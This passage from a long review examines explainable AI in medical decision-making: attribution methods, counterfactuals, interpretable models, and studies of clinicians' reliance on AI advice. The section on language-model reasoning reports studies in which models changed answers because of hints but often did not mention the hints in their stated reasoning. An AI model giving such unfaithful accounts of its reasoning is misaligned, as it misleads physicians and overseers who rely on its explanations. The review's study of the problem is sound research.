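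The choice is more troubling when the organisation making it has something to hide. Luxburg distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones. Without stating anything false, a bank that wants to avoid discussing an applicant's postcode could look for a baseline or another method that gives the postcode little credit.

### When methods disagree

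LIME, another common method, builds a simple stand-in for the network that is meant to hold only near one patient. For an X-ray, Chapagai and colleagues had the software blank out different parts of the image to make 1,000 altered copies, run the network on each, and fit a simple formula that predicted the scores from which parts were visible. Each part's weight in the formula is its reported importance. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, set out the general rule: choose the simple model g that minimises

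L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly g imitates the network f, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. As they point out, mathematics can't determine the right way to measure error, closeness or complexity, so somebody has to choose.

These choices lead to different answers. For the convolutional network, Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on which flags had their evidence concentrated in the chest (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME agreed much less with either (0.06 to 0.45). For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, and Grad-CAM differed from both. A hospital therefore can't pick the most dependable method once and use it for every network. A method's settings also affect its explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection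 in radar images, describes earlier work that hid parts of a picture behind a grey square and found that changing the square's size could shift the highlighted area.

Explanations that disagree may all be true, because they may answer different questions, as with the three baselines. But a physician who shows a patient one heatmap should know which method produced it and whether another method would have produced a different one.

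Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that explanations of models with identical predictions could give substantially different credit to the same features, especially when the models were of different types. If a hospital replaces its network with another that makes the same recommendations, it can't assume that the old explanations still apply.

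### A limit on what credits can reveal

A physician often can't learn from a feature's credit how the network would respond if the feature changed, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose her patient differs from the reference patient only in nodule size. The reference patient's 6 mm nodule gets an estimate of 5%, and her patient's 14 mm nodule gets 15%. The credits must add up to the difference, so size gets all 10 points, whatever the network does at other sizes. The estimate may still be rising at 14 mm in one network, while in another it may have peaked at 12 mm and started to fall. Size gets the same credit in both, so she can't tell from it whether a 15 mm nodule would score higher or lower.

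The theorem covers any method whose credits add up in this way and which treats features separately when the model does. These methods include SHAP and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the credits alone can't guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing. Increasing a feature with a positive credit may not raise the score, and the network may still use a feature whose credit is zero.

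This result describes the worst case across all possible networks, and one trained on real patients may behave more smoothly than those in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They suggest testing the network directly. For example, the physician's software could change 14 mm to 15 mm, run the network again and show her the new estimate.

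### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation makes a similar comparison. Browne and Swift, following Wachter and colleagues, define it as the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. The software searches for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the real input x but gives a different output.

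For the physician, a counterfactual explanation might be that a 10 mm nodule would have brought the estimate below the 10% threshold, so the software would not have recommended a biopsy. She can state this with confidence because anyone can check it by running the network again. But other counterfactuals are also true. A shorter smoking history might have had the same effect, and the software's measure of closeness determines which one she sees. A counterfactual also describes the network rather than the world. The borrower might raise her income to £45,000 by taking a second job that she can't keep, which would change the bank's decision without making her any more likely to repay.

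The method fails when the inputs are pixels. Browne and Swift show that the same calculation produces adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network confidently give the wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues suggested measuring closeness in a way that favours changing few inputs, but changing a single pixel has often been enough to fool a network. Browne and Swift's explanation is that a pixel doesn't mean anything to a person the way an income does to a loan applicant. "The estimate would have been 8% if these 40 pixels had been slightly darker" could be true and still give the physician nothing to discuss with her patient. A developer could instead smooth the nodule's ragged edge in the scan and rerun the network, but the edited scan may differ from real ones in other ways.

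Some software shows similar past cases. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) gives the example of a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease and displays the most similar retinal image alongside its result. One way to find similar images is to compare the lists of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for each image.

Past cases have known outcomes, so they are evidence about the patient as well as about the network. If the software retrieved 20 similar nodules and three were cancerous, the physician could report that. It would be weak support for the 15%, since three in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. It would be even weaker evidence of how the network reached its result. She may notice that all 20 nodules have ragged edges, when the network computed similar numbers for them because the scans came from the same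 machine. She should therefore be able to see what else the cases have in common.

### The reasons a language model writes

Many large language models, which are neural networks trained mainly on text, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The model generates this reasoning the same way it generates any other output, and it may leave out whatever decided the answer, so reading it like a colleague's notes could mislead the physician.

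Researchers use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They give the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that someone believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young extended the test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among the 10,276 answers that hints influenced, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people.

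In the physician's case, the referring doctor might have written "this looks like cancer to me". A language model could raise its estimate because of that sentence but cite only the nodule's size and the patient's smoking in its explanation. The physician would then treat the doctor's opinion and the model's estimate as two pieces of evidence when they were largely one.

A keyword count by Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of models' reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. This suggests that the answer discloses less than the reasoning before it, and a busy clinician may read only the answer. Young notes that three ways of scoring the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. Newer models may also behave differently.

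Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right in some cases. The doctor's remark might lead the model to examine the ragged edge, and the edge might then change the model's answer. The written reasoning would be true but incomplete. The omission still matters to someone who has to answer for the decision, because she would want to discount the remark.

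How much to trust a model's written reasoning may depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research showing that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. In other cases, models continue writing long after they have settled on an answer. The written steps of a long calculation are therefore more likely to be trustworthy than a paragraph of reasons given for a quick judgement.

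Medical studies have found similar problems. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three leading commercial models on medical reasoning and found systematic unfaithfulness in their explanations. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that the concepts models cited often had less effect on their correct answers than on their incorrect ones. A good exam score therefore doesn't show that a model's stated reasons are what led to its answers.

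*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) seems to suggest that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its diagnosis. Across 3,033 combinations of cases and models, the quality of the diagnosis and the quality of the written reasoning had a correlation of 0.85, and the paper concludes that the models were not just matching superficial patterns. But a model that settles on the right diagnosis first can also write good reasons for it afterwards. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, and that only an intervention can show whether it did. For instance, the hospital could delete the referring doctor's remark and run the model again.

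The physician can still check the written reasons against the scans and use any that are true, as with a colleague's rationalisations. But the reasons are poor evidence that the model ignored something it should have ignored.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only interpretable models?

An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation, because its users can follow the whole computation. Babic and Cohen call a model interpretable if an ordinary person can understand how each input contributes to the output. Their clearest examples are short decision trees and formulas with a few terms. They admit that the boundary is vague, since even a simple kind of formula becomes unreadable with a million terms. The physician could recompute her patient's total from a score sheet that added points for diameter, ragged edges and years of smoking, and she would see that nobody had included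 emphysema.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain black boxes. As Babic and Cohen report her view, an explanation is a second model that copies most of what the first one does. If the copy were perfect, the hospital could use it and discard the network. If it is imperfect, it is wrong about some patients. For example, if a simple copy gives the same recommendation as the network for 95% of patients, then for 50 patients in every 1,000 it explains a recommendation the network did not make. Even when the two agree, they may have reached the recommendation in different ways. Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful, such as a defendant's age and number of previous arrests.

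Her argument is strong against LIME and other simplified copies of the network. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which come from running the network itself, and against exact Shapley values, which are true statements about the network but are easy to read too much into. Ras and colleagues also describe networks that developers train from the start to produce an explanation along with the output. Her objection applies to these too if the explanation only appears next to the output and the output doesn't depend on it.

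Babic and Cohen make the argument a legal one, calling post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design". They imagine a law school that uses a black-box algorithm to choose students from their grades and test scores. A rejected applicant who asks for the reasons gets the output of a second program, which had no part in rejecting her. She can't rely on it to plan a better application, learn the actual grounds for the decision or judge whether anyone deserves blame. A Canadian bill of 2022 would have required organisations to disclose the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction", but by Babic and Cohen's argument, a post-hoc explanation may give only factors that could have led to it.

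Zerilli and others have pointed out that people also invent reasons after the fact, often without realising it. This weakens the contrast between neural networks and human officials, but it hardly justifies adding a second source of invented reasons. Babic and Cohen are more cautious than Rudin about interpretable models as a remedy. They accept that these models are sometimes less accurate, and they want lawmakers to weigh that loss openly before requiring them.

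In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will offset the risks. Members of the public may share his priorities. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a citizens' jury study in which participants were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

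They reply that an accurate output helps a patient only if a clinician responds to it well. Clinicians may ignore a system they can't understand, or fail to notice when it is wrong, so a slightly less accurate model that they can understand could lead to better care. The worry that clinicians will ignore the system looks weaker since the MASAI trial, in which radiologists used a network they couldn't understand and found more cancers. The worry about missed errors depends on whether people who understand a model catch its mistakes.

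Current figures on how often an interpretable model is less accurate, or by how much, are hard to find. Hatherley and colleagues say only that researchers "often" observe a loss when they restrict a model to make it readable. The loss probably varies with the data. A short formula may do well with a dozen measurements from a patient's record, but nobody can write a readable formula that finds cancer in millions of pixels. For the lung nodule, developers could use a network to measure the diameter and the edge, and a score sheet to turn those measurements into a probability. The physician could then check the 14 mm diameter herself, but the score would leave out any useful feature of the scan that nobody has named.

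A hospital can measure the loss by testing both models on the same past patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nodules were cancers, and the network recommended biopsies for 95 of the cancers and the score sheet for 91. If both recommended the same number of needless biopsies, choosing the score sheet would mean missing four more cancers, a loss of 36 units of benefit at the earlier example's 1:9 ratio. The patients would be no worse off if physicians could catch at least four more of the score sheet's misses than of the network's because they could see how the score sheet reached its totals.

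## Do explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad ones?

Experiments give little support to the idea, held by advocates of interpretable models, that physicians will catch more of a model's mistakes if they can follow its computation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice its large errors, because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports that people have not made significantly better decisions with interpretable models than with post-hoc explanations. Explanations of all kinds have a mixed record, and they seem to help most when they make the answer itself easy to check.

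### Counting good and bad reliance separately

To find out whether someone relies on advice appropriately, researchers need to record the person's own answer, the advice, and the person's final answer. If the physician would have chosen a biopsy anyway, her agreement with the network isn't evidence that she relied on it. Only the cases where they disagree are informative. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates that Schemmer and colleagues devised for these cases:

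- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept her own answer, out of all those in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

A physician who always deferred to the AI would have a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%. An explanation clearly helps a physician tell good advice from bad if it raises one rate without lowering the other.

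Counting how often people agree with an AI, or how often they are right, can hide a rise in overreliance. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars to judge whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Everyone saw verdicts from GPT-5.1, a language model, and the researchers chose the cars so that 75% of the verdicts were right. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with a written explanation for each.

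| Share of all decisions | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, participant agreed | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| AI right, participant overruled it | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| AI wrong, participant agreed (overreliance) | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| AI wrong, participant overruled it | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| **Agreed with the AI** | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| **Decided correctly** | 61.8% | 66.9% |

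The group with more information agreed with the AI more often and made better decisions, but it also accepted more wrong verdicts. Agreeing more often raised its accuracy because most verdicts were right. Anyone who had agreed every time would have scored 75%, better than either group. The same shift in behaviour would make people's decisions worse if the AI were right less than about 47% of the time.

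Mishra and colleagues did not ask participants for their own answer before showing the verdict, so some of the agreement in the table may be coincidence. Most researchers do ask first, and 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with more than one step.

Both rates from Schemmer and colleagues can also be calculated only when the correct answer is known. Fok and Weld call reliance judged this way outcome-graded. They contrast it with strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the advice was a sensible policy given what the person knew. Strategy-grading is fairer to the physician, since even good advice will often lead to a biopsy with a benign result, but it is harder to apply, and most of the evidence below is outcome-graded.

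### More agreement without better detection

Early results were discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which clinicians diagnosed written cases less accurately when they received recommendations from systematically biased models, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) found that an AI's suggested doses influenced what intensive-care doctors prescribed, but that adding a simple explanation did not significantly change that influence. Mishra and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that explanations did not improve it further.

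In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that the most ambitious aim of human oversight is for the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. They rank this above catching the AI's errors and taking over when it fails. A person who catches errors can still make the results worse by introducing others. In the used-car experiment, participants overruled the AI's correct verdicts in 20.8% of all decisions and its incorrect ones in 9.7%.

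Half of the participants in that experiment received explanations, which raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33), or about three more correct decisions in every 100. When the verdict was right, people agreed with it 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without. When it was wrong, they overruled it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations therefore led people to accept more correct verdicts, but there was no sign that they helped people overrule more wrong ones. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

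More worryingly, when the verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details agreed, people who were shown both verdicts overruled wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who were not. Yet the overall verdict was no more likely to be right when the two agreed, because the researchers had kept its accuracy at 75% either way. Both verdicts came from the same model, so participants may have mistaken them for independent evidence. Herbert might make the same mistake when his company's hiring system agreed with him, if it had learned from his own past choices.

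Explanations can also increase confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI was right about 76% of the time. They answered a question, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but the explanation made them significantly more confident. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted. Users' opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor guide to how it affects their decisions.

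Results were similarly mixed in the papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Explanations and other interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven papers, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the papers studied novices. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) list tasks far from medical practice, such as counting jellybeans and choosing medicines for imaginary aliens, and warn that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones.

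### Doctors and advice that is sometimes wrong

Expertise protects people only partly from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

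Training in AI did not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether using a model with these errors is worse than using no model.

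Chanda and colleagues studied whether doctors do better when they can check an AI's sources. They built a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. They then saw the system's answers and citations, judged whether each citation supported the system's answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

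Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance 64.6%, so the physicians were not deferring blindly. But both rates depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Physician's judgement of the citations | Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | Physician right, AI wrong: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
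| None supported the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Chanda and colleagues rightly call the top right-hand figure a safety risk. The physicians' policy was still reasonable, because switching to an answer with a supporting citation corrected 93 errors and caused 15. The system was right on 92.9% of questions where a majority of physicians found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. By the strategy-graded standard, many of the 15 physicians who gave up a right answer may have relied on the system appropriately. But the researchers did not randomly assign supporting citations, so the figures don't prove that the citations caused the switching. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously.

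Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a more encouraging result. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors.

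The study's figures do not fit that conclusion well. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone (25.0% to 30.6%). When GPT-4 was right, radiologists who saw its reasoning agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was incorrect. They do not seem to have checked the reasoning very closely.

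The model was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (right in 80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%). The benefit of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most. The model alone did better than every group of radiologists, so reasoning that simply persuaded them to follow the model would have raised their scores.

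*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models' suggestions helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and a written chain of reasoning did not restore it.

### When an explanation makes the answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld explain these mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a way out, and a person must decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI marks a route, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Tracing takes time only in proportion to the route's length because she doesn't have to explore dead ends.

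The AI can help her even if it is no better at mazes than she is. She can accept every route that works and solve only the mazes where the marked route fails, since a failed route does not prove that there is no way out.

A heatmap on a lung scan gives the physician no shortcut for checking the network's recommendation. It might colour the nodule, but she still has to examine the nodule's size, edge and growth to judge whether it is cancer. A SHAP credit of 6 points for size has the same drawback, because it describes the network's estimate and not the disease. Fok and Weld believe that most decisions are like this, and that no method of explanation can make them easy to verify. The physician's surest check is a biopsy, and she is trying to decide whether to order one.

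To support their account, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In five, people could use the explanation to check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair outperformed both in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were known. Their categories are also debatable. For example, Fok and Weld counted written rationales as checkable in one study of questions about long texts but not in another.

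Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea directly in five maze experiments with 731 people. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, often unconsciously. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, where checking a marked route saved much more work. Overreliance also fell when they made the explanations easier to follow or paid more for correct answers.

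As a rough example, suppose one in ten of the recommendations a physician receives is wrong, and catching a wrong one is worth an hour of her time. A check that reveals every error is then worth six minutes per patient, so she has good reason to make it if it takes two minutes and skip it if it takes twenty. If a two-minute check reveals only a quarter of the errors, it is worth a minute and a half, and she should skip that too. An explanation therefore has to make checking both quick and likely to reveal errors. Looking at a heatmap takes seconds, but it may reveal very few errors.

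Other findings fit this account. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged a chatbot's wrong claims about a dataset to be less accurate when each claim linked to the steps of the analysis than when they saw the computer code, probably because the steps were easier to inspect. The experiment did not measure what people decided to do. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Expertise may help because experts can check advice with less effort. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues found that explanations of skin diagnoses increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

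The type of explanation matters too, but the evidence doesn't point to a single best one. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts predicted people's incomes and occupations. Showing them similar past cases improved their performance, but highlighting important features did not. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that radiologists in a study by Prinster and colleagues did better with explanations that pointed to features of the patient's own image than with comparisons to typical examples. A radiologist can examine a feature that someone points out, but a novice may learn more from seeing how similar cases turned out.

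Fok and Weld regard faithfulness as largely irrelevant to individual decisions. They are right about the maze, where a marked route is useful even if the AI found the way out by some other method, and about a guideline that the physician can read herself. But if she can't verify the answer and has to combine the network's estimate with her own evidence, she still needs to know whether the network used the older scan. For the parts of the answer that she can verify, the software could show the line along which it measured the nodule, and the older scan beside the new one.

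### Deciding before seeing the advice

Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement requires the physician to reach her own diagnosis first. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that make people think before they can accept advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such techniques, such as delaying the explanation, reduced overreliance but also led people to accept correct advice less often. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which suggests that hospitals may have trouble persuading physicians to use them.

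Deciding before seeing the AI's answer does not prevent overreliance. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study did so, yet in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer. Deciding first also does not always make advice more useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of confidence in a first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. That is helpful if confident people are usually right, but it makes confident mistakes harder to correct. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards.

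*AI Consilium* reports a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which physicians received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, though neither reliably beat the AI alone. Deciding first also helps someone who must answer for the decision, because it leaves a record of what she thought before the network could influence her. A review board could then see whether she had changed her mind and ask why.

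### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that decision support systems stop making recommendations and start from the user's hypotheses instead. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), Miller objects to the usual approach of "recommend and defend", in which a system gives an answer and then tries to justify it. His alternative, evaluative AI, shows the evidence for and against each possibility and leaves the conclusion to the person.

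One way to produce such evidence is to calculate how strongly each finding supports a hypothesis. The weight of evidence that a finding e gives to a hypothesis h is

log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A finding's weight of evidence is positive if the finding is more common when the hypothesis is true and negative if it is less common. Suppose a ragged edge is three times as common in cancers as in benign nodules, and a lack of growth over two years is five times as common in benign nodules as in cancers. Using base-2 logarithms, the ragged edge has a weight of about +1.6 for cancer and the lack of growth has a weight of about −2.3. If one nodule in ten is cancer, the odds of cancer start at 1:9. The two findings change the odds to 3:45, a probability of about 6%, provided that the findings are independent among cancers and among benign nodules.

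The physician can question each entry. If she thinks an old infection caused the ragged edge, she can ignore that entry, which leaves odds of 1:45, or about 2%. A single estimate from the network would not let her do this. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this type for skin cancer that shows users the evidence for and against different diagnoses.

Tests of the approach have had conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that showing people weights of evidence led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than showing them either a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. Showing the weights also slightly increased under-reliance compared with recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants made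 little use of the evidence. A possible reason, based on the checking-cost account, is that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting a recommendation, and people unwilling to make that effort will gain little from it.

Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for large numbers of decisions. A physician with 60 scans to read in a morning could hardly weigh the evidence on every nodule, but she could do so for the few near the biopsy threshold, where her judgement makes the most difference.

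### Showing uncertainty or several possible answers

A system can indicate how likely its answer is to be wrong instead of explaining it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings that determined the light's colour. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

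This is some of the best evidence that a display can help doctors deal with wrong advice. The display showed them which recommendations needed a closer look but did not explain the advice. However, planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. In normal use, several models might share a mistake and produce a reassuring green light, which could make doctors less careful. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the traffic light, so we can't tell which of them helped.

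Explaining in words why an AI is uncertain has produced weaker results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the researchers expected such explanations to help people decide whether to agree with an AI. Participants followed the AI more often when it was more certain, and they rated explanations of its uncertainty as more helpful than no explanation. But they rated explanations of its verdict about as helpful, and had mixed opinions about how useful the uncertainty explanations were.

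Offering several possible answers can make people more likely to accept a wrong one. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, when the diagnosis at the top of GPT-4's list of five was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as those who saw a single wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. The ranking may also have made the top diagnosis look like a recommendation, in which case an unranked list might do less harm. Either way, physicians would need to know how often the list omits the correct diagnosis, which happened in one case out of five in this experiment.

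## Does being held accountable make people rely on recommendations more wisely?

In most of the experiments on explanations, participants lost little or nothing by following bad advice. The physician could lose a lawsuit or her job. She might therefore check the network's recommendations more carefully, because she will have to explain her decision. Or she might choose whatever is easiest to defend if the patient comes to harm, even when she believes the recommendation is wrong.

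### Answering for the procedure and answering for the outcome

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability makes people rely on automation more wisely in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They could make errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid gave no alert, or errors of commission, following the aid when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

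Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on how they performed in a simulated cockpit. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The physician is more like the pilots than the students. She already knows she is responsible, so a reminder may add little.

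Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, not with automation. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed that research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy, asks how they reached their opinion and has not revealed its own views. When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to shift their own views towards it.

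The physician may not see a review board as neutral if it has the network's recommendation in front of it. It also matters whether the board judges outcomes or her procedure. Suppose she declines biopsies for 100 patients who each have a 6% chance of cancer, below the 10% threshold from the earlier example. About six will have cancer. A board that judges outcomes might blame her for all six, which gives her a reason to biopsy everyone. A board that judges her procedure would ask whether she measured the nodule, looked for older scans and had good reasons for her estimate, which gives her a reason to make those checks.

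Scrutiny of outcomes can still reduce mistakes overall. Almog and colleagues (2024), whose work Albright cites, studied tennis umpires before and after tournaments began using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can publicly overrule their calls. The umpires made fewer mistakes afterwards, but they also called more balls in. Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires came to care 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out.

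### When a recommendation is costly to reject

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who learns something from a recommendation but also treats it as a default. If she rejects it and is wrong, she suffers more than she would have for the same mistake without the recommendation. She might suffer more because of an audit or public criticism. The effect might also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and the recommendation may set the point from which they measure both.

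Suppose the network scores a patient at 15% and recommends a biopsy. The patient grew up in the region with the fungal infection, and the physician knows that only 6% of such patients with this score have cancer. The threshold is 10% with the earlier values of 1 unit of harm for a needless biopsy (H) and 9 units of lost benefit for a missed cancer (B), so she should reject the recommendation.

Now suppose that missing a cancer after rejecting the advice would cost her another 9 units (D), because of the lawsuit and the damage to her reputation. Her own threshold becomes

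H/(H + B + D) = 1/(1 + 9 + 9) = 1/19, or about 5.3%.

At 6%, she orders the biopsy. For 100 such patients, the costs would be:

| Choice | Cost to the patients | Cost as the physician weighs it |
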